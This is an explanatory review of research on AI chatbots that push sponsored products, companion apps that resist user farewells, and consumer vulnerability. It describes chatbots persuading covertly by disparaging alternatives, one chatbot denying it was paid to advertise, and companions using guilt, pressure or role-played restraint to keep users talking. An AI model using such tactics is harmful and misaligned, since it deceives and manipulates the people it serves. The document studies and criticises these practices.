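- **Search with placement.** An ordinary search page showed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top and no label.
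- **Chat with placement.** A chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- **Persuasion.** The display was the same, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion.** The researchers also warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label beside each of these.
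- **Concealed persuasion.** The chatbot had instructions to persuade people subtly and hide that it was doing so.

Each person in the chat conditions talked to one of five leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The results did not differ significantly between models.

Afterwards, participants answered questions about bias and decided whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them change that decision.

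| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Average detection score | Kept the book | Kept it after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
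| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Persuasion added about 41 percentage points to the 20% expected by chance on Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence, compared with 7 points for placement in the chat and 2 for placement in search. The gap between the two kinds of placement could be due to chance, so talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it had a sales target.

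### How many people noticed?

Participants first said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said no got a detection score of zero. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the percentage of those books that were actually sponsored. Someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%.

The 17.9% for persuasion is therefore an average score across everyone, not the share of people who spotted the sponsored books. Only 22.3% of people noticed anything, but they scored 80.1% on average at identifying the books the chatbot was pushing. In the search condition, those who reported bias scored only 24.4%, little better than guessing.

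The score is harder to interpret where the books had labels, and the 35.1% probably understates how many people knew which books were sponsored. A customer who read every "Sponsored" label might still have answered that she noticed no bias, because she thought the chatbot had been open with her.

Concealing the persuasion reduced the share of people who noticed bias to about the same level as with placement alone, but it also roughly halved the chatbot's effect on choices, from about 41 points above chance to about 21. Few people noticed the more open persuasion either, so a firm that cared only about sales would have done better not to conceal it.

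### How the chatbots sold a book

To find out what the models had done differently, Salvi and colleagues sorted their tactics into six ways of promoting a book and five ways of disparaging one. Three AI models then checked every book description in 1,207 conversations for these tactics, and the researchers counted a tactic only if all three models found it. The three models' labels closely matched those of two human coders.

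The table gives the main tactics in the persuasion condition, with invented examples.

| Tactic | Example | Difference in use |
|---|---|---|
| Glowing language | "An absolutely unforgettable read" | 96 points more often for sponsored books |
| Personalisation | "You said you love the sea, so this is perfect for you" | 65 points more often for sponsored books |
| Praise that the shop's data can't confirm | "Critics still talk about the ending" | 43 points more often for sponsored books |
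| Appeal to popularity | "Readers everywhere adore it" | 33 points more often for sponsored books |
| Plainly false praise | An award that the book never won | 3 points more often for sponsored books |
| Caveats and warnings | "It can be slow in places" | 55 points more often for other books |
| Flat description | "A crime novel set in Leeds" | 42 points more often for other books |

The models also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another one. When they were told to hide their aim, they wrote only 29 more. They then described the other books almost as fully as the sponsored one, and personalised their praise about half as often.

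Caveats about the other books were the tactic most strongly associated with a sponsored choice. Customers were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot gave caveats about all the other books and none of the sponsored ones than if it treated them all alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personalisation. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded people more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. That may be right, but nearly every sponsored book was described in glowing language, so there were too few conversations without such praise to show how much it mattered. The models also chose their own tactics, and may have used more caveats with customers who were already easier to persuade.

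These tactics would be hard to police. DeepMind's eight manipulative cues include social pressure, which resembles the appeals to popularity, but they don't include faint praise. Fact-checking wouldn't help much either, because plainly false claims were rare. In the kettle case, the chatbot could call a rival kettle "fine for occasional use" and spend three paragraphs on the sponsored one without making a false statement.

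### Why did the label do so little?

The label and the warning together lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. They may still have had an effect, because the researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, and the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The researchers also ran the unlabelled condition in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with different people, which matters more when the gap is this small. But even a fall of 15 points would have left 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

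Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but didn't use this to judge the chatbot's advice. The label marked the book that the chatbot was promoting, but didn't show that the chatbot was also playing down the other four. Some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A label may satisfy a firm's legal duty to disclose an advertisement and still mislead customers about the advice they are getting.

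A fuller warning might work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. The most detailed disclosure told people before the conversation that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and exactly what instructions it had received. A banner above the chat repeated the warning. However, the conversations were about public policy. People may resist being told what to think about politics but not mind being talked into buying a novel, so the same warning is worth testing with a shopping chatbot.

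### Did people regret their choice?

In the persuasion condition, about 152 of the 404 participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar. After learning which books the chatbot had promoted, 26 of them asked for the money, while the rest, about five in six, stood by their decision. In the search condition, 10 of about 133 changed their minds.

The share of people who took the cash instead of their book did not differ significantly between the five conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot had convinced people, arguing that more would have taken the cash if it had merely pushed them into choosing books they didn't want. After people learned the truth, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, including the one with labels, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search condition.

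But a choice between a book and a dollar doesn't show whether someone would have preferred a different book. If the chatbot steered a customer away from a novel she would have loved and towards one she quite likes, she might well keep the second novel rather than take $1. A better test would let people exchange their book for any other after the debriefing. The figures also cover everyone in each condition, including those who chose an unsponsored book and had less reason to feel misled.

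Whether the chatbot manipulated these customers depends partly on the definition. Tarsney asks whether they ended up with something they would consider worse on informed reflection. Many probably did not, or got something only slightly worse, because every book came from a list of favourites and roughly matched their requests. Customers' satisfaction hardly matters on Klenk's definition. The chatbot would have promoted whichever book the computer picked, so it used its methods because they sold the book, not because they revealed a good reason to read it. By that standard it manipulated even the people who enjoyed their book, and it seems right that a satisfied customer can still have been manipulated. The finding is therefore evidence that the outcome did little harm, but weaker evidence that the process was fair.

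### What one cheap book can't show

The stakes were very low. Most participants gave up their book for $1, and in a pilot test almost everyone did for $2. Someone choosing a laptop with her own money has more reason to compare reviews. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed an obvious defence.

The whole session took about 11 minutes. Over months, customers might trust a shop's chatbot more, or notice that it always favours certain products. It is also unclear how the results would differ for people who seldom read. Frequent readers may know their tastes better, but they may also be more willing to try an unfamiliar book. Salvi and colleagues point out that real advertisers would match products to customers instead of promoting them at random, which could make persuasion more effective. One of the three researchers had received an eBay grant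 for work on ethical online selling, but none of that money went into this study and eBay had no part in it.

### Advertisements inside the answer

People also use chatbots for tasks unrelated to shopping, where they may not expect advertisements. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan tested a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers. It identified the topic of a request, picked a suitable product from a list, and built a profile of the user from the conversation. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise routine might get a recommendation for the calorie-tracking app MyFitnessPal.

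The experiment had 179 participants, who thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They used it to write, plan and draft work documents. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. Half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5, which left only about 30 people in each of the six conditions.

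According to an earlier version of the paper, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising conditions noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some assumed that the chatbot had mentioned a brand because it was popular, and others thought the links were sources. People who got unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o rated the chatbot more helpful and credible than people who got no advertisements did.

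Only 51.7% of the people shown the "Sponsored" link noticed it, and 2 clicked on it, according to Tang and colleagues' presentation of the study. (The earlier version of the paper gives the number who clicked as 3 in one place and 4 in another.) About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. One of them asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. The participant wrote, "It LIED to me," and the answer was at least deceptive.

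An advertisement in a chatbot's answer can also end up in the user's work. One participant asked for help with a cover letter, and the chatbot wrote that the applicant made classroom materials with the design tool Canva. If the participant had sent the letter, an employer would have read the advertisement as a statement about the applicant.

In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, Tang and Shin (2026) write that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products. The evidence for that is weaker than in the Princeton study, because the Michigan experiment measured opinions and what people said they would do, and nobody had to choose a product. Twenty-one participants planned to follow the chatbot's suggestions, but some may have seen no advertisements, and the suggestions included tips on baking bread. The chatbot advertised at every relevant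 opportunity, almost eight times per conversation on average. A commercial chatbot that advertised less often might annoy people less and be harder to detect.

### What commercial chatbots do now

ChatGPT's advertisements work differently from those in either experiment. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear below the answer, or beside an image while ChatGPT is generating it. They run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers. OpenAI doesn't show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Free users can switch them off if they accept a lower message limit. OpenAI says that by October 2026 the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

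If the separation works as described, ChatGPT's advertisements most closely resemble the placement conditions in the Princeton study, where promotion had little effect. But they are better targeted than randomly chosen books. OpenAI can select them using a person's past chats and ChatGPT's memory if personalisation is switched on. This option was not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Tang and Shin add that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram.

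By default, ChatGPT doesn't have access to the advertisements shown with its answers, so a user who asks about one has to share it with the chatbot first. This should make it harder for advertisers to influence what ChatGPT writes, but users can't check that the two are kept separate. Most of the Princeton participants couldn't tell from the conversation that their chatbot had a sales target. Salvi and colleagues therefore recommend independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behaviour, and a requirement to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals.

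A newer format comes closer to the persuasion condition. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that people can talk to after clicking on the sponsoring business's advertisement. These users at least know they have clicked on an advertisement, but the Princeton results suggest that this knowledge may not protect them much once the conversation starts.

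Advertisements can also be unlabelled when they reach a chatbot. Some chatbots and other AI agents fetch information through outside tools, which may return advertisements along with it. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined 6,499 advertisements from 226 of these tools and found explicit disclosure in only 7.6% of responses to general requests and 16.4% of responses to commercial ones. Even a chatbot with no sales target of its own might present an undisclosed advertisement as ordinary information.

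Customers may be able to protect themselves with a short request, such as asking for a table. In an earlier study, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently favoured it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test with 12 models and added short customer requests. The most effective request made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer on average in ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. The test had no human customers, though, and people who don't suspect the chatbot have little reason to make such a request.

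## What do companion apps do when a user says goodbye?

A companion app has to keep people talking, whereas a shop's chatbot has served its purpose once the customer buys something. The company behind a companion app would therefore rather a user didn't leave, and the app can reply when she says goodbye. Harvard's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes a working paper on these replies by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors.

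The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since users can simply close the app. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and farewells were more likely after longer chats. Most users apparently leave without saying goodbye, and those who do say it may be unusually polite or attached.

### Six apps and 1,200 farewells

De Freitas and his co-authors then tested six apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of human users. After four exchanges with the companion, GPT-4o sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's next reply. They did this 200 times per app, starting afresh each time so that earlier chats couldn't affect the result. The "1,200 real farewells" in their abstract were these scripted messages from GPT-4o, though the apps' replies were real.

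Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and agreed closely. The last example in the table is invented.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
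| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the farewell | "So what did you have for lunch?" | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The paper's results don't support the claim of "nearly half" in its closing discussion.

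Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. The researchers included it because they expected it to behave differently. Its results support their conclusion that manipulative farewells aren't inevitable, but one app can't show that the company's purpose made the difference. Advertising doesn't fully explain the results either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates of manipulative farewells, while Chai had the lowest of the five.

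The test may have provoked some of these replies. GPT-4o played the user and had instructions to ask follow-up questions, so the user left a lively conversation after four exchanges. "You're leaving already?", which belongs to the most common category, is a fairly natural response to that. "No, you're not going" is harder to excuse, although it may be part of the story when the user is talking to a role-play character.

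### What "14 times" measures

To find out how people react, the researchers built a companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4. In May 2025, 1,161 US adults chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Jessie either wished them a calm and peaceful day or used one of five tactics. The researchers did not test ignoring the farewell. A button to end the conversation then appeared, but people could keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for the additional time, but didn't know this in advance.

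| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Words written | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

Every tactic produced significantly more of all three than the neutral goodbye did. Harvard's announcement says that engagement rose "up to 14-fold", but this figure covers only the number of messages sent in response to the fear-of-missing-out tactic. It also measures the increase over the neutral goodbye, so the total was about 16 times as high (3.60 messages compared with 0.23). In practice, people sent three or four very short messages where they would usually have sent none, and stayed about 80 seconds longer, far less than the extra hour that Nina's companion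 app kept her up.

The neutral goodbye was also a weak control because it closed the conversation, whereas "I want to say one more thing" practically requires the other person to ask what it is. Any open question might have kept people a little longer, so a harmless one, such as whether Jessie should remember a recipe for next time, would have been a better control.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

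Participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether a message raised a feeling and whether people who had more of that feeling also stayed longer or wrote more. When Jessie used fear of missing out, curiosity fitted this pattern for time spent, messages sent and words written. Anger fitted it for all five tactics, but only for messages and words, which suggests that annoyed people replied quickly and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

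In a second experiment, people stayed longer when Jessie used fear of missing out, even though they didn't expect to enjoy the conversation more. Expected enjoyment averaged about 57 out of 100 with or without it, while curiosity rose from about 51 to 68. So people who wanted to leave didn't necessarily dislike talking to Jessie. Curiosity may not be why they stayed longer, though, because the researchers randomly assigned only the messages. A person in a talkative mood might have reported more curiosity and also written more.

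The questionnaire left out politeness, which was common in the transcripts. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these people answered politely, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively, while 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" even after Jessie had "grabbed" them by the arm.

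The participants knew that Jessie was an AI. Michal Luria, who studies dark patterns in chatbots, says in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI, but that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond. If she is right, the regular reminders of this that some US states require won't do much to help users resist a chatbot's plea to stay.

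### Does a longer relationship matter?

The second experiment also varied how long its 1,160 participants talked to Jessie before the farewell, either 5 or 15 minutes. The length made no significant difference to how well fear of missing out worked, so even a short chat seems to be enough to make users curious.

Ten extra minutes is too short to form a relationship, though, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with guilt-based pleas. They suspected that guilt has little effect between strangers, and evidence from long-term users supports this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites Replika users who describe guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle.

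For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but she said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". When another user tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, the character replied that it would kill itself if she left. She left, and is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

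Chen and Hiniker call such designs "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, for the product's benefit and at the user's expense. In one of their much gentler examples, a companion told a student to enjoy his day and added that it wanted to hear all about it that night. The message gives him a reason to return that night, though a considerate partner might say the same and the Harvard coders might well have classed it as a friendly goodbye. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, partly because the researchers approached some people who had already posted about their experiences online.

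### Is an angry reply a success?

Efficacy is usually measured by counting messages, and by that measure Jessie's pleas worked even on the people they annoyed, who wrote more before leaving. It seems wrong to call this successful manipulation. Someone who types "weirdo..." and closes the window hasn't changed her mind about anything. The plea was supposed to make her feel needed but made her cross, and her complaint is counted the same way as "tell me more". Klenk could still call the plea manipulative, because he judges the method and not how well it works.

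Curious users are a better example of success. Everyone in the transcripts who kept writing after "one more thing" showed curiosity, and only 4% reacted negatively. They had said they were leaving, but they stayed for something they didn't expect to enjoy more than a normal conversation. The researchers didn't ask whether they regretted it. A follow-up the next day could have shown whether people thought the extra time was worth it and whether they wanted to talk to Jessie again, which matters more to a company than 80 seconds.

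### What the tactics might cost a company

In the last experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using a fictional companion app and read its reply to a farewell. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after a reply that used restraint, 70 after one that used emotional neglect and 43 after one that used fear of missing out. The last average was not significantly different from the neutral one. The results were similar for warning other people about the app and for whether the company deserved to be sued.

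The tactic that kept people longest therefore had no measurable drawback, which makes it the most tempting one for a company. However, the neutral reply this time was "Okay. That's all for now", which is curt enough to put some people off, so comparing the tactic with it could have hidden a small drawback. Participants were also only saying what they would do with an imaginary app. A Reddit thread offers a little evidence of real annoyance. Someone who had talked to Jessie posted a screenshot, and other users called the chatbot "clingy" and "whiny".

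(The paper gives the total for its experiments as 3,300 nationally representative adults. The three samples actually add up to 3,458, and the researchers describe only the last two as nationally representative.)

When De Freitas's team asked people directly, they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, including the appeal to fear of missing out, but that appeal didn't put them off the app. These results suggest that people can recognize the tactic when asked about it, although De Freitas told Karpas that they aren't very good at detecting it. Noticing manipulation may still help at the time, because people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas.

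### Who wrote the plea?

De Freitas and his co-authors write that some companion platforms "actively exploit" the social rules of saying goodbye. Their audit can't establish this, because a chatbot's plea for the user to stay could come from the developer's instructions, from training or from imitating fiction. They leave the cause as a question for future work.

On some apps, another user may have written the character. The researchers picked popular characters at random on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, and users can create characters on Character.AI. A user created the character that threatened suicide in Chen and Hiniker's study, basing it on a book character who had a mental illness. An investigator would need the apps' private instructions and training records to separate these causes, but could at least run the same character on several models. Whatever the cause, a company can't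 easily claim it didn't know about the behavior after an audit is published.

An app's buttons and menus are easier to trace to the company than what its chatbot says. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the design of five popular companion apps in November 2025. Four of them (Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu) made it unclear how to unsubscribe. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens, so a user who leaves without saying goodbye may still be prompted to return.

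Rauh and colleagues also told each companion that they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika asked what was making them want to cancel, and Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character sounded slightly reproachful but walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of an expressionless face, with no text. This test comes closest to repeating the Harvard audit, but one message per app can't show how often the apps respond this way.

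Another audit, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 47,000 turns of real users' conversations, rather than simulated ones, with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. It focused on how each responded when people were vulnerable. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present. The study didn't measure farewells, and a question can be just what a lonely person wants. But if every answer ends with a question, the user has to be slightly rude to leave, even when the app never asks her to stay.

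All these results can go out of date quickly. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced the winning bidder for the app and its AI models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The new owner could change how the characters say goodbye, and the 26.5% from 2025 would then no longer describe the current app.

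## Which users are more vulnerable?

A companion app's plea to stay may delay a new user by only a minute or so, but it might have a much greater effect on someone who has talked to the app every night for a year, or who has nobody else to talk to. People usually identify those most at risk by group, such as children or lonely people. Whether that is the right approach depends on what makes somebody vulnerable, and researchers disagree about this.

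### A fixed trait, a passing condition or a shared position

The oldest approach gives certain groups extra protection because of traits such as age, which is roughly how EU law has defined the vulnerable consumer. Its great advantage is that a firm can know about the risk before a conversation starts. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, criticise lists of vulnerable groups but would still take account of whether a user is a child. A companion app may shape what a child expects from friends before she can question it, and her messages may not reveal that this is happening.

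Lists of vulnerable groups can be extended indefinitely. Xu and colleagues imagine a user who is 78, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. The rules for older, ill and isolated people may conflict, and if the strictest rule always applies, the users with the most problems lose the most features. A healthy 40-year-old whose marriage ended last week may also be vulnerable but isn't on any list. Labelling people as fragile can also insult them.

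In Edinburgh Law School's *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), the philosopher Florencia Luna explains that she wanted to avoid labels such as "old people vulnerable, pregnant women are vulnerable". She instead describes layers of vulnerability. A person can have several at once, each tied to a particular risk, and can lose one when her circumstances change. This fits the newly divorced man much better than a group label, but somebody has to notice his circumstances. An app that adapts to grief must first detect it, and a firm could use the same detection method to time its offers. Xu and colleagues want chatbots to respond to signs in the conversation without diagnosing or permanently classifying anyone, which would limit the danger but not remove it. Courts would also find loneliness harder to verify than age. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) warns that laws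 may leave vulnerable people unprotected unless they define vulnerability to manipulation more clearly.

Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that vulnerability is the normal condition of all consumers in digital markets. A firm designs its encounters with customers, tests different versions and records how each customer reacts. It can use these records to build a "persuasion profile", an estimate of which tactics work best on a particular person. They consider customers potentially vulnerable as soon as the firm holds such profiles, even if it never uses them. This approach puts the burden on the firm and avoids stigmatising anyone.

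Some critics object that if everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer identifies who needs help first. Helberger and colleagues, who cite this objection, answer that everyone is potentially vulnerable, but not to the same degree or to the same tactics. That is reasonable, but it leaves open who is more at risk. Their phrase "universal state of defencelessness" also seems too strong, since almost four in ten customers of Salvi and colleagues' persuasive bookselling chatbot chose a book it wasn't promoting.

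All three views could be partly right, but they imply different results. If group membership matters most, average susceptibility should differ clearly between groups. If circumstances matter most, the same person should react differently as their circumstances change. If the firm's position matters most, changing the design of the robot or chatbot should make more difference than changing who uses it.

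### Income, education and age

Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, tested whether some groups are easier to manipulate. They built a fictitious trading website that offered a financial product and asked for immediate payment from those who wanted it. The site used three dark patterns: shaming people for refusing, making the profitable option more prominent, and making an offer easy to accept but tedious to decline.

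The dark patterns worked on all groups, with only weak evidence that income, education or age made people more susceptible. They were less effective when people had to take the extra step of paying. Both results fit the view that the design of a dark pattern affects whether it works more than the characteristics of the user do.

According to Zac and colleagues, Luguri and Strahilevitz found in 2021 that less educated people were significantly more susceptible to dark patterns, while Di Geronimo and colleagues found in 2020 that the ability to detect them was unrelated to age, employment or education. Both findings can be true, because someone can notice a trick and still give in to it. A survey of Americans by Stango and Zinman suggests why education might be a poor guide to vulnerability. The median person showed 10 of 17 common decision-making biases, and biases varied more within the most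 educated group than between that group and the least educated one.

Small differences between groups are still easy to miss. To measure how a dark pattern's effect differs between two halves of a sample, researchers need about four times as many people as they need to measure its average effect with the same precision. Zac and colleagues tested buttons and menus, whereas a chatbot that can adapt its arguments might affect groups less evenly.

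People who are equally susceptible may also suffer different amounts of harm. A $40 subscription that is a nuisance to Ana could leave Ben, who is in debt, unable to pay his electricity bill. According to the foreword to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024), consumers in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to suffer harm from subscription traps and pressure selling. This is plausible and compatible with Zac and colleagues' results, but the review is mainly theoretical and doesn't measure the harm.

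### Older adults and a robot's emotions

Some ethicists worry that older people will believe a robot's displays of emotion and become too attached to it. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) studied whether this happens in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, taking the robot Pepper to two retirement villages. Fourteen residents, with an average age of 76, had eight educational sessions with it over four weeks. Ten of them met it both with and without emotional displays, and a control group of four met only the unemotional version.

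The robot's emotional displays didn't appear to affect how people accepted it, how they saw the interaction or how attached they became. Attachment also didn't clearly increase over the four weeks, although the researchers had expected it to.

This is only mildly reassuring. The researchers inferred emotional deception from questionnaires about acceptance and perception, so we can't tell from the results how many residents believed that Pepper had feelings. The paper's summary describes attachment as low to medium, but its table of participants lists two people with high attachment. Both had met the emotional robot, but so had 10 of the 14 residents, so this would happen by chance about half the time and is hardly evidence of an effect.

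Van Maris and colleagues recruited 17 people. One couldn't finish, and the researchers excluded two others because they scored very low on a test of memory and reasoning. Excluding them was sensible, since they may not have been able to give informed consent, but they may also have been the easiest to deceive. Because nobody under 61 took part, the study can't show whether older people are more susceptible than younger ones. A later paper by the team, *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions* (2021), concludes that there seem to be no adequate tools for measuring the ethical impact of long-term contact with such robots.

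### Dementia and two kinds of reasoning

Edith, who worries that nobody has fed her robot seal, is probably more vulnerable than most users. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* covers 26 studies with 558 participants and explains beliefs like hers with a theory of two kinds of reasoning. Fast reasoning recognises patterns without effort, so a seal that blinks and coos seems alive. Deliberate reasoning checks that impression against other facts, such as the fact that the seal runs on batteries. A false belief arises when deliberate reasoning doesn't correct the first impression, and dementia can make such corrections less reliable.

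This would explain why people's beliefs change. One participant recognised a robot cat as a machine on some days and took it for a real cat on others, especially when it purred and seemed to breathe. So the susceptibility that dementia causes can come and go, even though the condition is lasting.

The theory also distinguishes deception from play. Some people with mild dementia knew the seal was a robot but chose to treat it as real. Another participant said, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" So a carer who sees someone stroking a robot and talking to it can't tell from this alone whether the robot has deceived that person.

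The review offers the theory as an interpretation of the 26 studies, which didn't test it. It also reports signs that people in the later stages of dementia are more susceptible. But only 14 studies reported how severe the dementia was, and over half of the people they classified had a mild form. Most accounts of what participants believed came from carers and researchers.

Staff may have caused some of the false beliefs. Thirteen studies described how staff or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In five of these studies, staff or researchers kept up the illusion, for example by telling a man that the robot seal liked him. None of the 26 studies reported that anyone told participants the truth afterwards.

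There is some direct evidence of harm. Some people became upset when a robot cat miaowed and they couldn't give it what it seemed to want, and one person screamed when staff took a robot dog away to clean it and change its battery. Many studies also described benefits, such as calm and less loneliness, though only nine measured any benefit with numbers. The review advises carers to consider how the person is that day and to mention the robot's sensors when introducing it. It also says carers can go along with a mistaken belief but shouldn't encourage it.

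### Children, and people who are lonely or distressed

The evidence on children is more limited than public concern suggests. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal to adolescents, especially those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. Teenagers will probably spend more time with a chatbot they like, which increases their exposure to any manipulation, but this doesn't show that they are easier to manipulate. De Freitas's experiments on farewells recruited only adults. Researchers could test children's susceptibility with harmless choices, such as which of two stickers to take home. In the meantime, the argument from Xu and colleagues is a good reason for caution, even if children are no easier to persuade.

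*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of vulnerability in real chatbot conversations. The most common were social, including isolation, relationship crises and conflict with others, but mental health problems such as depression and anxiety were also very common. These findings show which vulnerable people are exposed to chatbots, but they don't measure how easily those people are swayed. Users with strong support from other people appeared more often than users whose support had collapsed, so having friends doesn't stop people from turning to a chatbot in a crisis.

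It is unclear whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, heavy use makes them lonelier, or both. Xu and colleagues use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for vulnerability that is created or worsened by an attempt to help. For example, a companion chatbot might ease someone's loneliness but take the place of friends who might have ended it. Researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot and follow them for months to find out how often this happens.

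A distressed person's risk also depends on the product. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used simulated users with different psychological problems. A chatbot may reinforce strange beliefs in a user prone to psychosis, or deepen emotional dependence in an insecurely attached one. When the simulated user showed signs of mania, versions of the chatbot Grok became extremely risky, while the other chatbots remained much safer. A person with mania might be far more vulnerable on one app than on another. Because no humans took part, the audit measured exposure to risky replies rather than the harm they cause.

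A chatbot's friendliness may add to the risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a belief. For example, a lonely man who picks the warmest companion he can find and tells it that his chest pain is only stress may be less likely to get a correct answer, even though he needs one more than most users do.

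### Does knowing about AI protect people?

Maciaszczyk and Kocot (2026), in *Psychological and Behavioral Determinants of Consumer Vulnerability to Dark AI Patterns*, surveyed 429 online shoppers in 2025. Respondents used five-point scales to rate their own susceptibility to manipulative uses of AI in online shops, as well as several attitudes and habits. The researchers then calculated the correlations between these ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative number means that one rating tends to fall as the other rises.

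| Self-rated attitude or habit | Correlation with self-rated susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 0.47 |
| Seeing offers as personalised | 0.42 |
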